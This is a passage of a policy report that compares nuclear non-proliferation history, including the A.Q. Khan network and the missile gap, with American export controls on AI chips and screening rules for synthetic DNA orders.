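| North Korea, 1990s to early 2000s | Designs, about two dozen centrifuges and lists of suppliers | North Korea built an enrichment plant |
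| Libya, until 2003 | Parts for a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, uranium and a weapon design | Libya gave up the programme before the plant could run |

Libya's order was the most ambitious, for a plant that could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. The plant needed roughly a million parts, far more than Pakistan could spare. The network had them made in workshops in several countries, including Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa, and sent them through Dubai. It also offered continuing technical help, as a legitimate engineering company would.

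The network's goods were often worse than advertised. Some of the second-hand centrifuges were so poor that Khan had to replace them, and much of Libya's equipment barely left its packing crates. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Libya's contacts with the network began about a decade before 1995, the date it first gave inspectors. Libya therefore had access to the network for nearly twenty years and still had no working plant. Like the biological weapons programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied, it lacked people who knew how to use what it had bought.

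Iran had more engineers and made better use of the help. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran probably could not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network. Other researchers doubt that a determined state needs a supplier like Khan, since more of the technology is now public and more manufacturers can make the parts.

### The BBC China and the confession

American and British intelligence agencies were watching the network by 2000. According to a New York Times report recounted by Frontline World, the CIA penetrated the Malaysian factory, and satellites tracked a shipment to Dubai, where workers transferred it to a German-owned ship, the BBC China. On 4 October 2003 the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers and had them unloaded in secret. The containers held thousands of centrifuge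 parts.

The United States and Britain could show the parts to others as evidence without exposing their informants. The two governments were already negotiating with Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, who renounced his weapons programmes that December. Libya then handed over equipment and documents that implicated Khan. Iran had also begun to admit that it had foreign suppliers.

Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had removed Khan from his laboratory in 2001 but had not arrested him. In early 2004 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told Musharraf that the United States would soon make its information about Khan public. Khan confessed on television that February. He said he had acted without his government's knowledge, which many experts doubted. Musharraf granted him a conditional pardon, and the government placed him under house arrest.

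### Why it lasted so long

The lists failed partly because they described goods, but the danger came from what a buyer planned to do with them. The network also divided the work so that most firms saw only part of it. The owners of the Malaysian factory seemed unaware of what they were making, according to Albright and Hinderstein. But the head of a South African firm admitted that he knew his equipment was for an enrichment plant.

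Membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group sometimes made proliferation easier. South Africa and Turkey did not enforce the group's rules properly, but because they were members, firms elsewhere could ship goods to them with hardly any checks. Malaysia, which was outside the group, had weak export laws and factories that could do precise work.

Governments also repeatedly put alliances ahead of enforcement. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter suspended aid to Pakistan over its enrichment plant. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance, and in 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration got Congress to waive the sanction for five years.

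In 1987, American customs officers arrested Arshed Pervez for trying to buy special steel for Pakistan's centrifuges. A recent law, the Solarz amendment, required the United States to cut off aid to a government whose agents did this, but officials disagreed over whether to apply it (National Security Archive, 2013). Kenneth Adelman, the head of the government's arms control agency, wanted to apply the law and warned that otherwise Pakistan would keep buying such goods and lying about it. The State Department worried that cutting off aid would weaken Reagan's position in talks with Moscow over Afghanistan. A court convicted Pervez, but Reagan continued the aid.

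Reagan's choice taught Pakistan that the threat of sanctions was weak, though it was not obviously foolish at the time. The Soviet army was in Afghanistan, and Pakistan might not have given up its bomb even without aid. James Leach, a congressman who urged caution, pointed out that the law's penalty was so drastic that the administration was almost bound to waive it. He suggested smaller sanctions, such as a partial cut in aid.

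Intelligence services had their own reason to wait, since arresting one middleman would warn the others, while watching him might reveal the whole network. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* reports that the network sold one set of plans at least 18 months after American and British agencies had concluded that Khan was running a smuggling ring. But the 2004 British review of intelligence called the network's dismantling a "remarkable tribute" to the agencies' work.

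Both judgments have some merit. Albright and Hinderstein report that news of the BBC China seizure came out too early and that some members of the network then apparently destroyed evidence, as the agencies had feared. But the benefits of watching depend on eventually acting, and the agencies could not take back designs that a customer had copied in the meantime. If Lubbers's account is right, surveillance of Khan began in 1975, before he had built anything.

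Finally, participants faced little risk. By early 2005 Pakistan had detained many people and prosecuted none of them, and it never let the IAEA question Khan in person. He left house arrest in 2009 and died in 2021, a hero to most Pakistanis. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer who organised much of the South African work, pleaded guilty there in 2007 and received a suspended sentence. Prosecutors had trouble because the evidence was spread across many countries, and some did not know what foreign investigators had learned about their own citizens.

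### What governments changed

In May 2004 the NSG decided that all members should adopt catch-all controls, which let a government refuse an unlisted export if the goods might be meant for a nuclear weapons programme. The United States already had such a rule in 1987. Catch-all controls deal directly with the inverter problem, but only if somebody knows or suspects what the buyer intends to do with the goods, and a company that accepts a plausible cover story will not ask for a licence.

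The Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in May 2003, targets goods in transit. Participating countries agree to share information and to stop and search suspicious shipments where the law allows. The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or budget, which made it quick to set up but dependent on each government's continuing interest. Albright and Hinderstein count the search of the BBC China as a success for the initiative, but also as evidence of its limits. The searchers took the Malaysian parts but missed others from Turkey, which went on to Libya. The mistake did no harm because Libya turned those parts over.

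UN Security Council Resolution 1540 was meant to cover countries like Malaysia. The United States proposed the idea in September 2003, and the council adopted the resolution in April 2004. It requires every state to make proliferation to non-state actors a crime and to maintain effective export controls. This closed a legal gap, because the NSG's rules are voluntary and apply only to its members. But many governments lacked the lawyers, customs officers and technical specialists to carry out the resolution, and no inspectors check compliance.

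Albright and Hinderstein went further and proposed a universal treaty under which countries would report sensitive exports and imports to a body, probably the IAEA, with the right to check them. NSG members told each other about the exports they refused but not those they approved, and did not routinely tell the IAEA about either. Separate approvals that looked harmless could therefore add up to a weapons programme without anybody noticing. Governments have not agreed to such a treaty.

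None of these measures can recover information. Albright and Hinderstein thought the network's library of designs and manufacturing manuals was the key to its success, and they feared that copies could form the core of a new network. Controls on goods have less effect once the knowledge has spread. Governments also face this problem in deciding when export controls apply to AI models, a question that SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, discusses.

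No network quite like Khan's has come to light in the past two decades. Iran and North Korea have instead run their own purchasing operations, using methods Khan developed as a buyer. Salisbury's RUSI article identifies North Korea as the most likely future seller, because it has the technology, needs money and once helped Syria build a reactor. Its leaders would probably approve any sale themselves, so other countries could not stop it by asking them to arrest a rogue scientist.

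### Nine nuclear-armed states

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy's forecast of up to 25 is a poor measure of what the non-proliferation system achieved, because he meant it as a warning and wanted governments to prove it wrong.

Four countries followed the United States in building nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1964, or about one every five years. At that pace, about 13 more would have done so by 2026. Only five did, and one of them, South Africa, later gave its weapons up. This comparison is only illustrative, since the countries most able and eager to build a bomb would have gone first, but proliferation clearly slowed.

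Controls are one explanation. They ended the French plant project in Pakistan, raised the price of Pakistan's centrifuges and probably slowed Libya. Yet Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all got around them, so controls seem better at delaying a determined state than at stopping it. Delay can be enough if a government later changes its mind, as Libya's did.

Alliances can also discourage proliferation. A country under American protection has less need of its own bomb and more to lose by building one. South Korea and Taiwan both had covert nuclear programmes in the 1970s, and the United States pressed both to stop. But Britain and France built bombs while they were American allies, and Pakistan's alliance with the United States protected its programme from sanctions.

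Cost must have discouraged some governments from seeking nuclear weapons, but it cannot explain the overall pattern, because Pakistan and North Korea are much poorer than dozens of countries that never tried.

The simplest explanation is that most states did not want nuclear weapons enough. The technology Khan stole belonged partly to the Netherlands and West Germany. Both had centrifuges, money and engineers, so a lack of equipment can't explain why they did not build a bomb. But how much a government wants the bomb also depends on the factors in the other explanations. A government can feel safe without one if it has a strong ally and believes that its neighbours are not secretly building their own, and inspections and controls help it to believe that.

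Most plausibly, alliances and a lack of desire for nuclear weapons kept the number of states seriously seeking them small, and controls slowed those few. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to copy the system for AI, because controls that can slow a handful of determined states may do much less against a technology that almost every government and large company wants. The works discussed here do not draw this inference.

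### The charge of inequality

India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India has long called the treaty discriminatory because it separates five recognised nuclear powers from everyone else. Khan's contempt for Western controls drew on the same grievance. The Dutch foreign minister agreed when the United States asked for help against Pakistan in 1978, but worried that developing countries would again complain of discrimination.

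Defenders reply that without the unequal treaty there would have been more nuclear states, not disarmament, and that countries without the bomb gain most when their neighbours don't have it either. This is a strong argument for joining the treaty, but the nuclear powers are still bound by their own promise to pursue disarmament. Three review conferences in a row have failed, which suggests that many parties have lost patience.

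The suppliers have also made exceptions to their rules for countries they favoured. In 2008, at the request of the United States, the NSG exempted India from its main condition for nuclear trade, even though the group had been created in response to India's nuclear test. Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one, but China, by then an NSG member, continued to supply Pakistan with reactors.

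Resentment matters in practice because export controls now depend on countries that had little part in writing them. Albright and Hinderstein expected some developing states to resist Resolution 1540 on the grounds that its requirements should come from a negotiated treaty rather than the Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers hold permanent seats and vetoes. A government that thinks the rules are unfair can pass the required law and then give its customs service no money to enforce it.

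## Controls on AI chips and synthetic DNA

Khan's buyers could order centrifuge parts from ordinary engineering firms in many countries, so a refusal from one firm rarely stopped them. Controlling an input works better when few companies make it and buyers cannot do without it. In AI and biology, the inputs that come closest to meeting these conditions are the advanced chips used to train AI models and the synthetic DNA laboratories order from specialist companies. The United States has restricted exports of the chips since 2022, and in November 2026 it issued a policy on DNA orders, backed by penalties.

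### Why hardware is easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing hardware is the most practical AI input for governments to control because it is a physical product. By contrast, anyone with access to data and algorithms can copy them, and skilled people can change employers or countries.

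Large AI installations are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Few companies make advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan made most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplied, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing them. By contrast, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

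Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium, since both are slow, expensive processes that governments might monitor. They admit two limits to the comparison. Chips give off no radiation, so customs officers cannot find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material. And anyone who downloads a published model or steals a model's weights can skip the training.

Sastry and colleagues concede other limits. Training becomes more efficient every year, so reaching a given level of ability takes fewer chips. Some specialised models may be dangerous even if they take little computing power to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Refusing to sell chips to a country also gives it a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. Monitoring data centres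 can expose private or commercial information, and companies may try to capture a government body that decides who gets computing power. Sastry and colleagues therefore want controls to cover only very large AI clusters and governments to review the thresholds at least once a year.

### American export rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, issues the controls. They have tightened over four years, but "in fits and starts", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

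| Date | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell the fastest AI chips to China | Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers |
| October 2023 | Tightened the performance limits and covered more countries | Nvidia designed another permitted chip, the H20 |
| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights | The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule |
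| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Nvidia's sales of the H20 to China stopped |
| July–August 2025 | Agreed to grant the licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with a 25 per cent charge | Licensed sales reached $2.4 billion in one quarter of 2026 |
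| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips in other countries to Chinese companies | Nvidia said it had stopped its licensed sales to China |

The first two rules had the same weakness as the nuclear trigger list. They defined a product by its characteristics, so a manufacturer could design one that fell just outside the definition, as Nvidia did openly and legally.

The reversals of 2025 and 2026 raise a different problem, because the government can now earn money from the chip sales it licenses. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the government did not put its 15 per cent arrangement into a regulation when it announced it. For the H200, it charges a tariff on imports instead. It can do this because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they pass through the United States on their way to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*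 reports that the tariff is 25 per cent and that Nvidia's licensed sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government earned about $600 million in that quarter.

A government that earns money from exports has a reason to approve them, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had a reason to approve reactors. This is an inference, and the rule of November 2026 is evidence against a simple version of it, because BIS said that the Treasury, which receives the tariff revenue, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. According to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Department of Commerce was holding back tighter controls. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying that Lutnick had not wanted to damage relations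 with China. American officials made a similar calculation about Pakistan in the 1980s, when they put the war in Afghanistan ahead of enforcement.

One argument for selling older chips to China doesn't depend on revenue. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and Chinese developers who can buy it have less reason to help build up a Chinese competitor. But that argument doesn't justify the 25 per cent tariff, which would not make the chips safer if they were too dangerous to sell.

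Nvidia itself has now stopped selling AI chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced this on 17 November 2026 without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for exports to China and left the post the week before. Nvidia's board also set up a committee on national security and export controls.

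### Smugglers and their buyers

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months despite the controls. Both figures are estimates because usually only smugglers who get caught leave a public record.

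Prosecutions are better evidence of how chips are smuggled than of how many are. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They alleged that the group bought the chips through a Florida company that had a property firm's name but had never handled a property sale. The next month, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of exports and attempted exports. On the same day, Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, one of the chips in that case.

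In another case described by dpa-AFX, an indictment alleges that smugglers put serial-number labels on dummy servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. Officials also suspect Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer based in Singapore, of passing on chips. In the summer of 2025, the Department of Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the Justice Department later took the lead in the investigation. These suspicions don't prove that Megaspeed did anything wrong, but officials had doubts about a major buyer more than a year before they tightened the rules on its region.

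Chip smugglers use front companies, false destinations and some of the same transit countries that Khan used. Malaysia, for example, had a factory that made centrifuge parts for him, and it now has data centres full of American chips. But Khan's suppliers could plausibly say that they did not know what a motor part was for, whereas an AI chip is a finished product with a serial number and an obvious use. Nvidia also dominates the market, so it is in a much better position to question a suspicious order than most of Khan's suppliers were, though it has far more money at stake.

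### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy chips could often rent time on them in other countries, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that companies used data centres in Southeast Asia to do so. Nuclear smuggling has no real counterpart, since Khan's customers could not use someone else's centrifuges remotely to enrich uranium.

Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter of AI chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or other restricted countries. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre may need permission if it later starts renting them to such a company.

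BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Using the assumptions in Sastry and colleagues' paper, each H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second, and a developer gets about 30 per cent of that in practice. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American AI laws and bills, would then take:

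*10^26 ÷ (750 × 990 trillion × 0.3) ≈ 450 million seconds, or about 14 years.*

A training run the size of GPT-4's, about 2 × 10^25 operations, would still take nearly three years. The limit therefore seems low enough to prevent a Chinese company from training a leading model at a single rented site, but high enough to allow smaller ones. The limit's effect is less clear when a customer rents from several unconnected sites. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work, so a company might stay under the limit at each of several separate ones. Using separate sites would be awkward for training a large model but less so for running copies of a finished one.

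Nuclear catch-all controls failed when a supplier accepted a plausible cover story. The new export rule for AI chips makes it harder for suppliers to do this. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a data centre will not provide information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

Most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass the chips on. US-headquartered companies are exempt but must report monthly. This exemption resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trust in its members, which Khan's associates exploited in South Africa and Turkey, and it is safer than that arrangement only if somebody checks the reports. BIS also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those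 that online shops use, but outsiders may find it hard to tell what a rented chip is running.

Controls on AI chips will need foreign governments' help. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Sastry and colleagues think this kind of evidence makes computing detectable. China's foreign ministry called the American rule economic coercion.

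The Indian Express also mentions a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting that their developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. If the study is right, the controls did not keep Chinese developers from using advanced chips. The study does not show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, and the two problems have different remedies.

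### Checking where a chip is

A chip that could prove its location would make some smuggling easier to detect. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such a check for advanced chips sold abroad. One way to do it is to have a trusted server send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

*maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2*

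If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the network may be busy.

In 2025, Nvidia objected strongly to proposals to build location tracking and remote "kill switches" into chips. It argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit any hidden control, and that customers would stop trusting American technology. The commercial worry was realistic. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door.

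The security objection is much stronger against kill switches than against location checks, because a chip can answer a timed message without giving anyone the power to turn it off. Even a simple feature needs careful design, though. Nvidia weakened its own case by developing optional location software, which Reuters reported in December 2025. But a smuggler would not choose to install it, and a law would leave out the many chips already in use unless their owners could update them. A location check would have helped with dummy servers in a warehouse, but it cannot show who is renting a chip, so it would not have revealed a Chinese customer using a data centre in Malaysia.

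### How DNA sellers screen their customers

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA and RNA, known together as nucleic acids, from companies that make them. Before shipping an order, the company screens it by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, then decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards largely agree on checking customers. A company should verify every customer's identity and, if an order includes a sequence that could help make a dangerous biological agent, also ask whether the customer and the intended use are legitimate.

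Even if skill is a bigger obstacle to biological weapons than material, screening synthetic DNA orders is attractive because it requires little from most scientists and gives someone a chance to notice a suspicious one. In a June 2026 open letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity specialists in asking the United States to make screening compulsory, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. ChinaTalk points out that screening places little burden on AI developers, so the rule was easy for them to support.

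The DNA synthesis industry began screening voluntarily. In 2006, a purchaser obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without proper checks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) counts this among the early warnings. Several companies later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen orders and customers. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the industry acted partly to ensure that any government requirements would be well reasoned.

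Some experts preferred voluntary screening to regulation. *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that binding rules take too long to write and are hard to change when technology changes, and recommended voluntary guidelines supported by government policy. The American chip rules partly confirm this, since officials have had to rewrite them repeatedly. But voluntary screening has a drawback that guidelines cannot remove.

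A company that screens DNA orders has to buy or build software, employ people who can assess doubtful orders and make some customers wait. A competitor that doesn't screen can deliver faster. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* warns that companies that screen may therefore lose business, and that there is no agreed way to verify a company's claim that it screens. Buyers with bad intentions would also tend to choose a company that doesn't screen, so voluntary screening can cover most of the market and still miss the most dangerous orders.

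### What international bodies can do

The Australia Group is biology's nearest equivalent to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and now includes more than 40 governments and the European Union. Members agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment that need an export licence. The lists also cover genetic material from listed pathogens and some DNA synthesisers. American export rules include these lists, and under the 2024 US screening framework, sellers were to check orders against them.

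The group's decisions are not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia is a member. Its lists also cover only exports, so they don't by themselves require sellers to check customers in their own country. Domestic sales make up much of the market, and a person planning an attack may not need to buy from abroad.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that grew out of work by NTI, tries to lower the cost of screening by offering sellers free software. It also helps develop common standards. The software is most useful to small companies that cannot afford their own system. But IBBIS cannot require anyone to use it, so a seller that would rather not screen its orders can still decline to.

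In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, a technical standard for screening. According to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, it was the first such standard that countries negotiated globally, but no country has to adopt it. China is especially important because, by ChinaTalk's count, it has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers. ChinaTalk wants Washington and Beijing to discuss screening in their AI talks, since neither government has a strong reason to oppose it.

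### Where the rules stand

US rules on synthetic DNA have also been unstable. In 2024, the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy it only from companies that screened orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* records that President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace that policy within 90 days. They issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works.

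Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must use certified suppliers to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen orders of 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) or more with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test whether suppliers catch dangerous orders. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

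This improves considerably on letting companies certify themselves, which failed with defence contractors' cybersecurity. But the policy applies only to federally funded buyers, and an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but a later president could revise it, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress may not provide.

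MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt called the policy a worthwhile start but worried that someone could split an order among several suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in the journal Science. Each supplier would then see only a harmless part, as Khan's workshops often did. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* proposes legal protection for suppliers that share information about suspicious activity. The new policy also requires screening systems to report flagged orders to federal authorities, who could connect reports from different companies.

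Congress could require every DNA supplier to screen orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have sponsored one bill, and Representatives August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan a narrower one. NTI wants the next Congress to combine the two bills and cover every supplier. Major American DNA companies have endorsed such legislation, which would make their less careful competitors pay for screening too. Their interests seem to match the public's here, but the details could still favour the largest companies. Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks, and *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* says that fear of it has made agencies reluctant to enforce screening. It proposes that industry lead the writing of standards, with government support. As with the design basis threat, companies should advise on methods but not decide how much danger is acceptable.

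Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and national governments. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want to sell to American laboratories would have to meet them. This worked only partly for nuclear technology, since Khan's customers did not need access to the American market. A DNA company with enough customers at home does not need it either.

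### How good screening has to be

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, an organisation that works to prevent biological catastrophes. It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

Suppose that exactly 80 per cent of suppliers screen, and that 90 per cent of those would stop a particular dangerous order. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then has a 28 per cent chance of getting the order:

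*1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28*

If nobody reports refusals, the buyer can try other suppliers, and the chance that at least one of three fills the order rises from 28 per cent to about 63 per cent (1 − 0.72³). If the first refusal promptly leads to an investigation, the chance stays near 28 per cent. If the buyer knows which suppliers don't screen, the chance approaches 100 per cent.

The example is simplified, but it shows why Sentinel Bio also wants to prevent outsiders from learning which suppliers might let an order through. It also strongly supports compulsory reporting, which may protect the public more than a small improvement in the software. The remaining 28 per cent is far too high for anyone to rely on screening alone.

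### When the input is no longer scarce

Controls on an input weaken when people need less of it or can get it another way. In biology, benchtop synthesisers could let customers make DNA themselves instead of ordering it from suppliers. The new American policy requires the machines it covers to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older machines are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA.

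AI developers regularly give away the models that all that computing power produces. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that openly released models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Sastry and colleagues think running one copy of a large model might take only a few dozen chips, and smaller models can run on much less hardware. Chip controls can still limit how many copies a state or company runs at once, but they offer little protection against an attacker who needs to run only one.

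The November rule also formally removed the export classification for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. The United States gave up a control on copying models that it had never enforced, while tightening its controls on the machines used to train them. Restoring the classification would not help with open models, which anyone can already download.

Falling costs make the problem worse. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Sastry and colleagues' assumptions imply that renting enough computing power to train GPT-4 would have cost about $100 million. If the power needed kept halving every eight months and the price of computing halved every two years, the same performance would cost about $400,000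 after four years:

*$100 million ÷ (2⁶ × 2²) ≈ $390,000*

Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 5 to 14 months, which puts the cost of the training between about $30,000 and $2.3 million. The trend may also have changed since 2023. Even at the high end, many small companies could afford the training, and a threshold based on the number of operations would not cover it.

Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on computing may determine when people get a capability and who gets it first, but not whether it eventually spreads. Toner called the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an adaptation buffer. Nuclear controls sometimes delayed proliferation by years. An AI developer's lead over open models is much shorter, and nobody can say how much shorter it would be without the chip controls.

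If the developer of a new AI model gives software companies early access, a delay of four months could be enough for them to use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar model. It would rarely be enough to develop a vaccine. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and even with an unusually fast effort, Britain did not authorise its first vaccine until that December. Gronvall therefore wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness as well as screening. Much of that work has to begin before anyone knows which pathogen or AI model will cause the emergency.

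## The missile gap and the claim of an AI arms race

In February 1960 American intelligence agencies forecast that by mid-1961 the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States. It had four at that time. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap, and it influenced defence budgets and a presidential election before satellite photographs disproved it. AI companies and some officials now argue that the United States must build AI quickly because China is trying to overtake it. If they have misjudged China, the United States could again take expensive risks because it wrongly believes a rival is racing it.

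### How 500 bombers became 500 missiles

The mistake began with aircraft. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American military attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it showed and would soon build them faster. In 1956 the intelligence agencies predicted that it would have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then studied the planes' tail numbers and found some ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, so the factory was probably making bombers in batches of five instead of ten. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap.

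The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The analysts decided that Moscow had switched from bombers to missiles, though they could also have concluded that they had misjudged Soviet aims. Kaplan writes that Air Force Intelligence simply kept the number 500. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the agencies warned in December 1957 that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

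Much of the trouble came from confusing Soviet capacity with Soviet plans. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department official, explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the early figures described how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and that critics of the government compared them with the number the United States actually planned to build. It was not until January 1960 that the Defense Department started telling Congress what the Soviet Union would probably do.

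The table shows the February 1960 forecast, which was already much lower than the first, next to the number of launchers CIA analysts later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Most agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the range that the other agencies gave, although people often blame the Air Force for the missile gap. Its forecasts for later years were much more extreme, and for mid-1963 it expected seven times as many launchers as the Soviet Union actually had.

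### Looking for missiles that did not exist

By August 1958 American radar had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told CIA director Allen Dulles that there must have been more. Convair needed about twenty tests before it could rely on a missile, so he was right that six did not fit a forecast of hundreds of Soviet missiles. But the forecast was wrong, and an official review found no missing tests.

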